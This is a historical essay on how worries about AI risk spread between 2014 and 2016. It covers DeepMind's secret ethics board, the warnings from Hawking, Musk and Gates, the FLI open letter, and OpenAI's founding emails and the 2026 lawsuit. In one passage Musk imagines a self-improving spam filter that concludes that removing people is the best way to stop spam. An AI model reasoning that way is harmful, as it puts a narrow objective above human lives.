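In January 2016, when DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player, a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis whether he would publish anything about the ethics board. He answered that the board had met and was "progressing very well", but that it was internal and discussed confidential matters. He said its purpose for now was to teach its members about the issues. A few months later, in MIT Technology Review's *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he said he would probably disclose the members' names "shortly". The members included lawyers and businesspeople. He also said DeepMind's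 engineers did not yet need ethical advice on new experiments, because "We're nowhere near anything we would be worried about."

Isaacson, Musk's biographer, writes that Musk was a member of the ethics board, that it met only once, at SpaceX, and that Musk thought it worthless afterwards. Musk was not a neutral witness, since he had tried to stop the sale and had long competed with Google by the time Isaacson wrote. But neither Google nor DeepMind has published a list of members, minutes or a decision that would contradict this account.

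By January 2017 the Guardian had asked both companies about the board several times and had received only one on-the-record answer, from Hassabis at the AlphaGo announcement. DeepMind was more open about a separate board for its work with British hospitals, which first met in June 2016, included the editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and was to publish a yearly statement. Lucid.AI, a much smaller company in Texas, had named all six members of its own ethics board. Bostrom defended DeepMind's silence. He told the Guardian that because the board was meant for long-term questions, getting it right probably mattered more than speed. He also said he knew of no other small company that had secured such a promise from a large buyer.

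Because the board was secret, Google's promise to create it demanded little of the company. Lin and Selinger had worried in 2014 that Google might have agreed to the board only to please DeepMind, and outsiders never received enough information to rule that out. Later in 2017 DeepMind opened a research group on ethics and society, whose staff worked alongside its engineers but had no part in designing products. The board that Google had promised remained secret. It was separate from the outside advisory council on AI that Google dissolved after protests in April 2019. Slashdot's *Google Cancels AI Ethics Board In Response To Outcry* (2019) records that the company said it was "going back to the drawing board".

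## Reasons given in public warnings, May 2014 to mid-2015

In the spring after Google bought DeepMind, well-known scientists and executives began to warn the public about AI. If the sale had persuaded them, some of them would probably have mentioned it. Nobody cited the price in the warnings that drew the most attention. Two of those warnings refer to investment in general terms, and the rest rely on an argument, private knowledge or someone else's authority.

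### The scientists' article

Stephen Hawking wrote the first of these warnings with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They timed it for the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine. *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* was online by 22 April 2014 (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), and The Independent ran a lightly edited version on 1 May.

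As evidence of progress, they listed self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show Jeopardy! (IBM's Watson, which they did not name), and Siri, Google Now and Cortana, the voice assistants of Apple, Google and Microsoft. They called these mere symptoms of "an IT arms race fuelled by unprecedented investments" that also drew on increasingly mature theory, but did not say who was investing or how much. They did not mention DeepMind or the ImageNet result, although both were more relevant to general learning machines than voice assistants were. Watson had won in 2011 with methods that owed little to deep learning.

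They probably chose examples that newspaper readers would recognise. Russell, at least, came to find DeepMind's work striking. In December, Business Insider's *Google Has An Internal Committee To Discuss Its Fears* (2014) quoted him as saying the Atari program had "shocked" people.

In the article, Hawking and his three co-authors argue that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does. They cite Good's intelligence explosion and warn that a self-improving machine might outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. In their view, the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects depend on whether anyone can. They compare humanity to people who hear from a superior alien civilisation that it will arrive in a few decades, and who do almost nothing to prepare.

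A reader could delete the phrase about investment without weakening any of these steps. It supports only the claim that progress is rapid and likely to continue. The scientists treated spending as a cause of progress, whereas the journalists tried to infer Google's expectations from the price it paid. Spending on researchers and computers makes machines improve sooner whatever the buyers believe, so a company that only wants better photo search contributes as much as one that wants AGI. Bengio's objection that companies had ordinary products in mind therefore does not weaken the scientists' point. But their point concerns only when powerful machines might arrive, and gives no reason to think that the research leads towards dangerous ones.

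The scientists were concerned about AI before the article appeared. In a notice for Cambridge's philosophy faculty, Moss (2014) pointed out that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were all on the advisory board of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Hawking had joined by the autumn of 2013, before the DeepMind sale. Tegmark had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, one of the four organisations that the article praised for doing serious research. The Independent's notes on the four men listed their posts and prizes but not these ties. The article is therefore better evidence of what they thought would persuade readers than of why they had become concerned themselves.

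Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because a machine could redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held humans back. He described existing AI as primitive but useful. When he spoke alone, he did not cite investment in AI as a reason for concern.

### Musk's changing grounds

Musk spoke about AI more often than the scientists did, and his reasons varied with the occasion. On 17 June 2014, CNBC interviewers asked about his recent investment in Vicarious, a Californian AI start-up. He replied that he had also invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and that he had no interest in the financial return. He liked "to just keep an eye on what's going on", Weiss (2014) reported the next day in *Elon Musk*. He mentioned the Terminator films and said that nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition, but when the interviewers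 asked which dangers he could do something about, he said he did not know. The interviewers had raised the subject because of his investment, which in this small way brought AI risk to public attention.

On 2 August Musk tweeted that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the month before, was worth reading, and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". In early October he spoke to Isaacson, his later biographer, at a conference in San Francisco. Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, reports that he said nobody realised how quickly AI was advancing. Musk then gave a version of Good's argument. He imagined a spam filter that keeps improving itself and has a harmful utility function, the measure of success it tries to maximise. It might conclude that getting rid of people was the best way to stop spam.

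Musk added that Mars would be no refuge, because the catastrophe would probably follow people into space. Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, had made that point to him privately over lunch at SpaceX two years earlier. Musk did not name his source, so only listeners who knew about the lunch could tell where the argument came from.

Musk gave the least support for his most famous remark. At MIT on 24 October, someone asked whether he planned to enter the field, and he answered that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that "we are summoning the demon". Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, adds that he called for international regulation. Musk offered no evidence of progress and no argument beyond the image of a man with a pentagram and holy water who wrongly believes he can control the demon. Nevertheless, the University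 of Georgia Institute for Artificial Intelligence's newsletter piece *Super-AI years away, if ever, but people still worry* (2015) said he had arguably set off the wave of articles about AI as a threat, and began its account with this interview.

In November a private email in which Musk gave a different explanation became public by accident. Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers debate, briefly published it as a comment under an essay that questioned fears about AI. According to SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, he wrote that progress in AGI was incredibly fast and that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast. He expected a risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. The site removed the comment, but International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence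 in 5 Years* reported that his spokespeople had confirmed it was real.

No other warning from these months supports the access explanation so directly. Musk was writing privately, so he had less need to give reasons that would sound respectable in public. But he still wanted to convince someone, and a claim of inside knowledge can help because the other person cannot check it. In the LessWrong thread *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, one member with a technical background objected that watching demonstrations and chatting with chief executives did not make Musk an expert. Another guessed that Musk had been talking to Shane Legg. If so, Musk had gone further than Legg, who in 2011 had seen only a small chance of human-level AI by 2018. The phrase "something seriously dangerous" is vague and could cover much less than human-level AI, but nothing that clearly fitted it had happened by the end of the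 first five years.

Musk also wrote that he had never raised the issue until recent months. That was true only of his public remarks, since Isaacson describes him pressing Page about the dangers well before the sale. His private concern cannot explain why he began to speak out in mid-2014, but Google's purchase of DeepMind might. Musk had tried to stop the purchase, and after January he no longer had shares in DeepMind and had failed to persuade Page. If so, he was reacting to Google's control of the laboratory rather than to the price it paid. No statement of his from 2014 confirms this, and he may have spoken simply because CNBC asked him about Vicarious.

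Facebook's leaders tried to change Musk's mind. On 19 November 2014 Zuckerberg invited him to dinner in Palo Alto with LeCun, another researcher from Facebook's laboratory and two other executives. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, reports that Musk was not persuaded, and that a few weeks later he phoned LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. LeCun and Ng, whom the bidding had made prominent, both rejected the warnings. Ng said in 2015 that he worried about evil machines no more than he worried about overpopulation on Mars.

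LeCun, Ng and Zuckerberg all had direct exposure to leading laboratories, so exposure alone did not make people afraid. Musk's contacts at DeepMind were founders who had worried about AI risk since before they started the company. He may have learned from their results how fast the research was moving, but he could only have learned to fear it from the founders themselves.

### The open letter and Musk's grant

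At the start of 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought leading AI researchers together with lawyers, economists and risk specialists at a private conference. Jaan Tallinn, another of the institute's founders, helped fund the conference, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who directed the Cambridge centre. The institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, followed, along with a 12-page paper on research priorities. The institute announced the letter on 11 January and gave "rapid progress in AI" as the reason for it (Future of Life Institute, 2015). The letter itself is more cautious and claims a broad consensus only that research is "progressing steadily".

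The signatories first list successes in speech recognition, image classification, self-driving vehicles, machine translation, walking robots and question answering. They then write that once a technique leaves the laboratory and becomes commercially valuable, "even small improvements in performance are worth large sums of money", which prompts more investment in research. They call this a virtuous cycle, because the research brings further improvements that are worth paying for.

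The passage attributes high spending to ordinary commercial returns, which weakens the inference that buyers who pay a high price believe in very powerful machines. It still gives readers a reason to expect steady progress.

Of these texts, only the letter and the Hawking article cite investment. Both state, in almost identical wording, that the potential benefits are huge, that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, and that nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies that intelligence. All four of the article's writers signed the letter, which directs questions to Tegmark. The two references to investment therefore probably come from one small group and should count as little more than one piece of evidence. That group included Russell, who could judge the research himself and had no need to infer its quality from what companies paid.

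The letter was mild and did not mention extinction or superintelligence. It said that AI systems "must do what we want them to do" and asked for research to ensure this. According to the University of Georgia Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the accompanying paper covers privacy, autonomous weapons and jobs, treats control as a long-term theme, and discusses an intelligence explosion only near the end, with some doubt about whether one could happen. This helps to explain why LeCun could sign a few weeks after his dinner with Musk. Hinton, Bengio, Norvig and all three of DeepMind's founders also signed, and the total eventually passed 8,000. The signatures were evidence that researchers considered the subject worth studying, which is the sense of credibility used here, but not that they expected a catastrophe.

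Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, twice what he had invested in DeepMind. He already sat on its advisory board with Hawking, Russell and Bostrom. The gift does not show where his concern came from, but it is stronger evidence than his interviews that the concern was real, because it brought him no shares and no seat at a laboratory. Still, $10 million was a small sum for a man of his wealth.

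### Gates and The Economist

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also expressed concern on 28 January 2015, when a Reddit user asked him how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence* quotes his reply: "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He wrote that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, but that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He agreed with "Elon Musk and some others" and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

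Gates gave a rough timetable and a name, but no evidence for either stage. In another answer that day, he predicted that computers would be very good at vision, speech and translation within ten years (Design News, 2015), without connecting this to the danger. Not all of Microsoft's own researchers shared his view. A few days earlier, Eric Horvitz, a director at Microsoft Research who had signed the open letter, had said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented great risks, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*.

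Two months later, on 29 March, Gates and Musk discussed AI at the Boao Forum, a business conference in China. Robin Li of Baidu interviewed them (Weintraub, 2015, *Baidu CEO Robin Li interviews Bill Gates and Elon Musk*). Li had tried to buy Hinton's company and had since hired Ng, so he knew well what the technology cost. Musk compared AI to nuclear research, in which releasing energy is easy and containing it safely is very difficult. Gates said he took the risk just as seriously and would "highly recommend" *Superintelligence*, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence*. By then, his stated grounds for concern were this book and the opinion of a fellow executive.

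The Economist made AI its cover story in May 2015 and disagreed with the warnings. Its long briefing, *Rise of the machines*, ran under the line "Artificial intelligence scares people—excessively so" and opened with Musk's speech at MIT. Korbonits (2015), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, described the briefing as an in-depth survey, mostly of deep learning. Chace, in *The Economist's curious articles on artificial intelligence*, praised its explanation of the technology but criticised its conclusion that nobody need worry about superintelligence because today's computers have neither volition nor awareness. In an accompanying editorial, the magazine still thought it "prudent for societies to plan for how to cope", even if full AI was a distant prospect.

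The Economist joked in its report on the DeepMind sale. Fifteen months later, prompted by what Musk and Hawking had said, it discussed the risk seriously and at length before rejecting it. This coverage made the claim credible, though not accepted. Gates had also cited Musk. Much of the concern in 2015 thus passed from one famous person to another, so the first few speakers' reasons matter more than those of the people who followed them.

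### How far to trust the stated reasons

The table lists the reasons each speaker gave, as published or reported at the time. It leaves out The Economist, which was responding to the warnings.

| Speaker | Date | Spending | Result | Argument | Private access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek | April and May 2014 | Yes, no sums | Yes, consumer products | Yes, Good's | No |
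| Musk on CNBC | 17 June 2014 | No | No | Films only | Yes, as an investor |
| Musk on Twitter | 2 August 2014 | No | No | Yes, Bostrom's book | No |
| Musk with Isaacson | October 2014 | No | Speed only, no example | Yes, self-improvement | No |
| Musk at MIT | 24 October 2014 | No | No | No | No |
| Musk's email to Edge | November 2014 | No | Speed only, no example | No | Yes, DeepMind |
| Hawking on the BBC | December 2014 | No | No | Yes, self-improvement | No |
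| Open letter | January 2015 | Yes, no sums | Yes, six kinds of task | Very little | No |
| Gates on Reddit | 28 January 2015 | No | No | No, cites Musk | No |

Only scientists mentioned investment, and they used it to explain why progress would continue. Musk and Gates, who understood acquisitions well, did not cite it. If spending had persuaded elites, business people with no training in AI should have been the most likely to cite it.

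This counts against the spending explanation, but only moderately, because people leave out reasons that sound weak. "Google paid a lot for it" is a poor argument to make in public, while a philosopher's book or a law of physics makes a good one. Someone impressed by the price might read Bostrom and then recommend him without mentioning the price. A speaker citing a price would therefore be stronger evidence for the spending explanation than a speaker not mentioning one is against it.

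The same habit also helps the argument explanation. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) said that Musk's and Hawking's comments seemed "heavily informed by Superintelligence". That may be true of Musk's autumn remarks, which came soon after he recommended the book, but not of the scientists' article or the CNBC interview, which both came before it. MIRI had helped develop the ideas Bostrom presented, so it was not a neutral judge of their influence.

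People may also be wrong about their own reasons, or may explain why they hold a belief rather than why they spoke up about it. Dates and actions help to check the reasons they give. Hawking had joined the Cambridge centre's board, and Musk had bought shares in DeepMind, before anyone outside a small circle could have known what a deep-learning company was worth, so the published prices cannot have started either man's concern. There is no comparable record for Gates from before 2015, so this check cannot rule out that the prices prompted his.

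Spending could still have affected the audience. In 2012 the press had illustrated a warning from eminent Cambridge academics with pictures of the Terminator, and by 2015 similar warnings had led to a cover story in The Economist. In a newsletter at the time, the University of Georgia Institute for Artificial Intelligence attributed the new attention to AI in 2014 partly to speech and image recognition in consumer products and partly to "a flurry of purchases of AI and robotics companies by Google and Facebook", and observed that there had been no grand theoretical breakthrough that year. The institute qualified this explanation with "perhaps", and was explaining only why people noticed AI.

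They also surveyed their own students, staff, alumni and associates. Of the just over 70 people who replied, 32% believed that AI would at some point pose a significant threat to human existence, but 66% thought it worthwhile to fund research into possible harms. Among the 11 present and former faculty members, nine saw no existential threat and seven still favoured the research. The sample was very small and self-selected, but most of the respondents who doubted the danger still supported research into it.

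Private messages written at the time are better evidence of motive than interviews, because the writer is trying to get something done and does not expect the public to read them. Musk's email to Edge and the investor Sam Altman's 2015 emails to Musk about Google's lead in AI are examples.

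## The founding of OpenAI as a reply to Google, 2015

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably "worth a conversation".

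The exchange led to OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT. It became public because Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints it from the court record. OpenAI published other emails that year to answer the lawsuit, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets. Each side released what suited it, and the published copies leave out some names and passages. But in 2015 the writers had no lawsuit to prepare for and were trying to raise money and hire people.

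### Altman's plan

Altman thought he could get many of the "top ~50" people in the field. In January 2014, Bengio had estimated that there were about 50 deep-learning experts in the world. Under Altman's plan, a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the researchers would be rewarded like employees of a successful start-up.

Altman sent Musk details on 24 June. The laboratory would try "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", and would start with seven to ten people. Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, would govern it and decide how to use the technology when it was not obvious what would be best for the world. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator's start-ups. The value of those shares did not depend on what the laboratory built, so the researchers would gain less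 from selling a dangerous system. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

Most of these provisions are about ownership and control. In November Altman added that the laboratory's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. DeepMind's founders had asked Google for an ethics board with a similar purpose, but had to rely on the company to set it up. Altman wanted to write the safeguard into the organisation from the start.

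### The $1 billion pledge

On 22 November Greg Brockman, another founder, sent Musk a draft of the public announcement. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, less than a sixth of what Google had paid for DeepMind. Musk told them to name a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide.

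Musk chose the number for its effect on readers. He expected researchers, and the public he hoped would root for the project, to judge a laboratory by its money, much as outsiders had judged DeepMind by its price. This is good evidence that at least one influential businessman believed large sums made an AI project credible. But he wanted that credibility for OpenAI as an employer and a rival to Google, not for the claim that AI was dangerous.

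OpenAI received far less than Musk's figure of $1 billion. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reports that, by the company's own account, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. That suggests a total of around $135 million, or about a seventh of the pledge. According to trial documents cited in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Musk contributed $38,191,066 between 2016 and 2020. He became visibly irritated at the trial when OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on whether he had backed off his commitment (Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026). The shortfall does not prove that he was insincere in 2015, because his email had set no date for paying and he left the board in early 2018 after a dispute over control. But readers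 who took the $1 billion as a measure of OpenAI's resources greatly overestimated them.

### Counteroffers and pay

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, during that year's NIPS conference. Two hours before the announcement, Altman wrote to Musk that he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make massive counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI the next day. He said DeepMind had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", and asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk first asked whether Ilya Sutskever, one of the three people in Hinton's company, had given a solid yes. Altman replied within the hour that Sutskever had just given his word.

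Altman was passing on a rumour about offers from DeepMind, and no published email shows that they arrived. OpenAI still raised pay for fear of them. Brockman later reported that the founding team had received offers of $175,000 each, and that the day after the launch OpenAI added $100,000 and asked each of them to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

In February 2016, while deciding what to offer new recruits, Brockman sent Musk a list of what competitors paid.

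| Employer | Yearly pay | Whose pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $275,000 salary, plus Y Combinator shares | The founding team |
| DeepMind | $250,000 in total | An offer to one OpenAI founder, who thought he could get $300,000 |
| Google | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares | Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher OpenAI wanted |
| Facebook | $800,000, much of it in shares | Andrew Tulloch, whom OpenAI was also recruiting |
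| Facebook's AI laboratory | About $1.25 million | A spoken offer to another founder |
| Apple | $550,000 in cash, presumably plus shares | Several people |

These figures are second-hand, and candidates may exaggerate a rival's offer. But Brockman needed accurate numbers to set his own offers, so the figures are better evidence than Peter Lee's quarterback comparison two years earlier. They show that a few researchers could earn around a million dollars a year by early 2016, though the one DeepMind offer on the list was modest.

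Sutskever was an exceptional case. He testified in 2026 that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026)). Less than three years before he left, Google had paid $44 million for Hinton's company to get Sutskever and two others, but it could not keep him. He estimated in court that his stake in OpenAI had become worth about $7 billion, though he could hardly have expected that when he joined a nonprofit.

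Musk told Brockman to "go higher" than the salaries he had proposed. Unless OpenAI hired the world's best people, he wrote, "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He added that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress. He saw its philosophy as "one mind to rule the world", and had also suggested calling the new laboratory Freemind, to contrast with DeepMind.

### Musk's testimony in 2026

Musk gave a shorter account when he testified in the case in federal court in Oakland, California, in April 2026. According to his testimony, quoted in The Indian Express, he asked Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk said that when he objected, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who favours their own species over others. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" Musk told the jury.

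Musk also said that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf) reports that he said he wanted an open-source nonprofit as a "counterpoint" to Google. He claimed to have had the idea for OpenAI, chosen its name, recruited the key people and provided all the initial funding. He said that Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin had repeatedly tried to keep Sutskever at Google, and that Page never spoke to him again after Sutskever left.

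Musk had strong reasons to tell it this way. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, he owned a competing AI company, and his case depended on the claim that he had founded a charity and others had taken it from him. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and had "sour grapes" (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026). During cross-examination, Savitt suggested that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in charge (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). Even an honest witness would have had trouble recalling the order of events after eleven years.

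Whether the quarrel with Page could have influenced the founding depends on when it happened. Roytburg reports that Musk placed the conversation in 2015. The New York Times dated it to July of that year, while Isaacson dated it to 2013. If July 2015 is right, Altman had already proposed the laboratory, and Musk had already agreed to the June plan, before Page called him a speciesist. If Isaacson is right, the insult could have made Musk more willing to agree, but he then waited about two years, and Altman wrote first. Musk and Altman had talked about AI before the emails, so Musk may have given Altman the idea, though his guarded reply in May does not read as if the idea was his.

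The emails support other parts of his testimony. Musk helped recruit Sutskever, offered to phone anyone who was wavering, and called hiring his "absolute top priority". They also show Altman securing Sutskever's final promise and Brockman writing the offers, so Musk was one recruiter among several. His fear of Google is the best-supported part of his testimony. He expressed it repeatedly in private, and he had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind.

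On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case the same day. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022 for the different claims, and the jury found that any harm to Musk had come earlier. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict does not settle whose version of 2015 is correct. The judge had told both sides that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (AM 920 The Answer's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney in trial over company's evolution*). In July Musk still intended to appeal.

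### Who would own AGI, and whether it was possible

Google's purchases could have made OpenAI's founders fear that one company would own AGI, or convinced them that AGI was possible. Only the second effect would support the claim that people inferred the technology's power from the prices Google paid.

The evidence for the fear of ownership is strong. Altman named Google in his first message, before he had a plan, a budget or a name for the project. He may have chosen the words to please Musk, who was by then famous for his public warnings about AI. But the same concern runs through emails on pay and governance for years afterwards. In September 2017, when Musk wanted initial control of a planned for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis could create one, but they did not want a structure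 that would let Musk do it either. Musk replied that he had had enough. In December 2018, after he had left the board, he wrote in an email listed by The Tech Emails Files that humanity's future was unfortunately "in the hands of Demis".

Google's purchase of DeepMind did little to show whether AGI was feasible, and the price was only weak evidence of what Google expected. But people who already thought AGI was likely learned from the sale that Google controlled a leading attempt to build it.

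The early emails contain very little argument about whether AGI was possible. Altman treated its arrival as nearly certain in his second sentence and gave no reason. Sutskever set out the case in July 2017, writing that five years of progress had shown that neural networks "were right all along" and that much faster computers would let researchers find the missing ideas. He thought AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware.

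Musk did connect AGI to money in one email. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and that this did not sound crazy to him "given their resources". Sutskever answered the same morning that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that large clusters of computers mattered less than the people who had such ideas. Musk treated Google's money as a cause of progress, as Hawking and his co-authors had in 2014, and did not infer from the price that Google knew something. He had worried about DeepMind since 2012, before Google owned it, so the money can only have changed how soon he expected the danger.

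The lack of discussion about whether AGI was feasible is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who start a laboratory to build AGI already believe it can be built and don't need to persuade each other. Altman could have been impressed in 2014 by the price Google paid for DeepMind and not mentioned it a year later.

### A faster race

OpenAI's founders wanted to stop Google from controlling AGI, which meant bidding for the same researchers. This began to affect pay within a day of OpenAI's launch. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that if OpenAI published its work but could not seriously compete, it might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free. He put DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 at about $250 million, not counting computers. That was nearly twice what OpenAI's nonprofit raised in total.

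Musk conceded the point more broadly in a July 2026 interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist. He said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic had then split off from OpenAI and become the leader in AI, and that these actions had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". The transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), prints this passage under the interviewer's name, but the speaker is plainly Musk. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) attributes the same points to him.

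He is probably right about the direction of the effect, though nobody can measure its size. Facebook, Baidu and Microsoft were already competing with Google in 2014, so the race would have continued without OpenAI, and Musk exaggerated when he told Minton Beddoes that Google had had "more or less a monopoly". The admission also suited him. He said that if every course of action speeds up AI, one can "be sad about it or join the club", and by then he had his own for-profit AI company.

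## Separating spending from results in the record of 2012–2016

Emails from OpenAI's founders show what motivated them. Most people who began to take AI risk seriously in these years left no comparable record, so the remaining evidence is mainly about when attention grew and what had happened shortly before.

### How much attention AI risk received

The longest measurement comes from Fast and Horvitz (2016), *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, which used more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to May 2016. Fast and Horvitz kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated how closely each paragraph concerned AI and how optimistic it was. They also marked which hopes and concerns it expressed, from a list that included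 people losing control of powerful AI systems.

The share of articles mentioning AI began to rise steeply in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz call the cause "unclear", but note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, on the long-term future of AI. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting. The rise began three years before the ImageNet result and Hinton's auction, so neither can have started it. Optimistic articles also outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years.

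Fear of losing control more than tripled its share of AI articles from the 1980s, but Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions in 30 years, fewer than eight a year. If mentions appeared at random, the yearly count would typically vary by about three in either direction, so a rise from eight to eleven would mean little. They also counted a concern as present if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express the concern.

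These yearly figures can show that the fear grew over decades, but not which event of 2014 made it grow, because one data point covers DeepMind's sale in January, Bostrom's book in July and Hawking's BBC interview in December. The study's keywords don't identify the cause either. Both "start-ups" and "doomsday" were among the keywords most strongly tied to AI articles in 2010–2015, but this is weak support for the spending explanation. A keyword needed only two AI articles to qualify, and the two words may never have appeared together.

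Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Fear of losing control followed a similar trend in those posts. But Reddit users discuss news stories, so this check is not independent of the press.

The spending explanation is mainly about people who follow business news, and for them the Wall Street Journal is a better guide. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that the share of the Journal's articles about AI risk was low before 2016, stood at 0.31% in 2016, two years after the DeepMind sale, and reached 7.70% in 2025, with a sharp increase after 2022. The study covers risks that matter to investors, a much broader category than machines escaping control. If the purchases had persuaded business readers in general, the Journal would probably have covered AI risk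 more, though these figures would not show whether a few dozen executives had been persuaded.

Academic publications are hard to count because the search terms are loose. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* gives yearly Google Scholar totals for "artificial intelligence safety" of 26,000 in 2012, 29,800 in 2014 and 34,600 in 2016. The totals grew about 15% in each two-year period, slower than the 27% between 2010 and 2012. But the same search returns 683 results for 1980, when hardly anyone was writing about the subject, so most of the hits probably come from papers that happen to contain all three words.

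Google's monthly search data would be detailed enough to separate the effect of DeepMind's sale from that of Bostrom's book. Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2022) used this data in *Super forecasting the technological singularity risks from artificial intelligence* to compare searches for AI, cybersecurity and cyber risk from 2004 to 2021. As they explain, Google does not publish the number of searches, but sets the highest point on the chart to 100 and scales everything else to match. A rare phrase plotted beside a popular one therefore stays near zero even if searches for it change. Their comparison covers AI in general, so it cannot show whether anyone was searching for its dangers.

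Funding is the most specific measure. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) adds up the budgets of organisations that worked explicitly on reducing existential risk from superintelligent machines.

| Year | Spending on AI safety | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Almost entirely Bostrom's institute at Oxford and MIRI |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | The same two, with the first researchers in industry |
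| 2016 | $6.56 million | More than 50 organisations |

Spending on AI safety almost doubled each year, but from a tiny base. Google reportedly paid $650 million for DeepMind, about 370 times what the whole AI safety field spent in 2014. The field's low spending is consistent with a complaint Eliezer Yudkowsky made in the middle of that year. The blog post *The AI Safety Landscape* (2016) recalls him claiming, "somewhat plausibly", that virtually nobody outside MIRI was working on existential risk from AI.

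The growth in 2016 came partly from a single donor, Musk, who gave to the Future of Life Institute. According to the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the first round gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers. AI Impacts assumes that the researchers spent none of it before 2016 because money moves slowly through universities. The funding series therefore lags behind the change of opinion it might measure.

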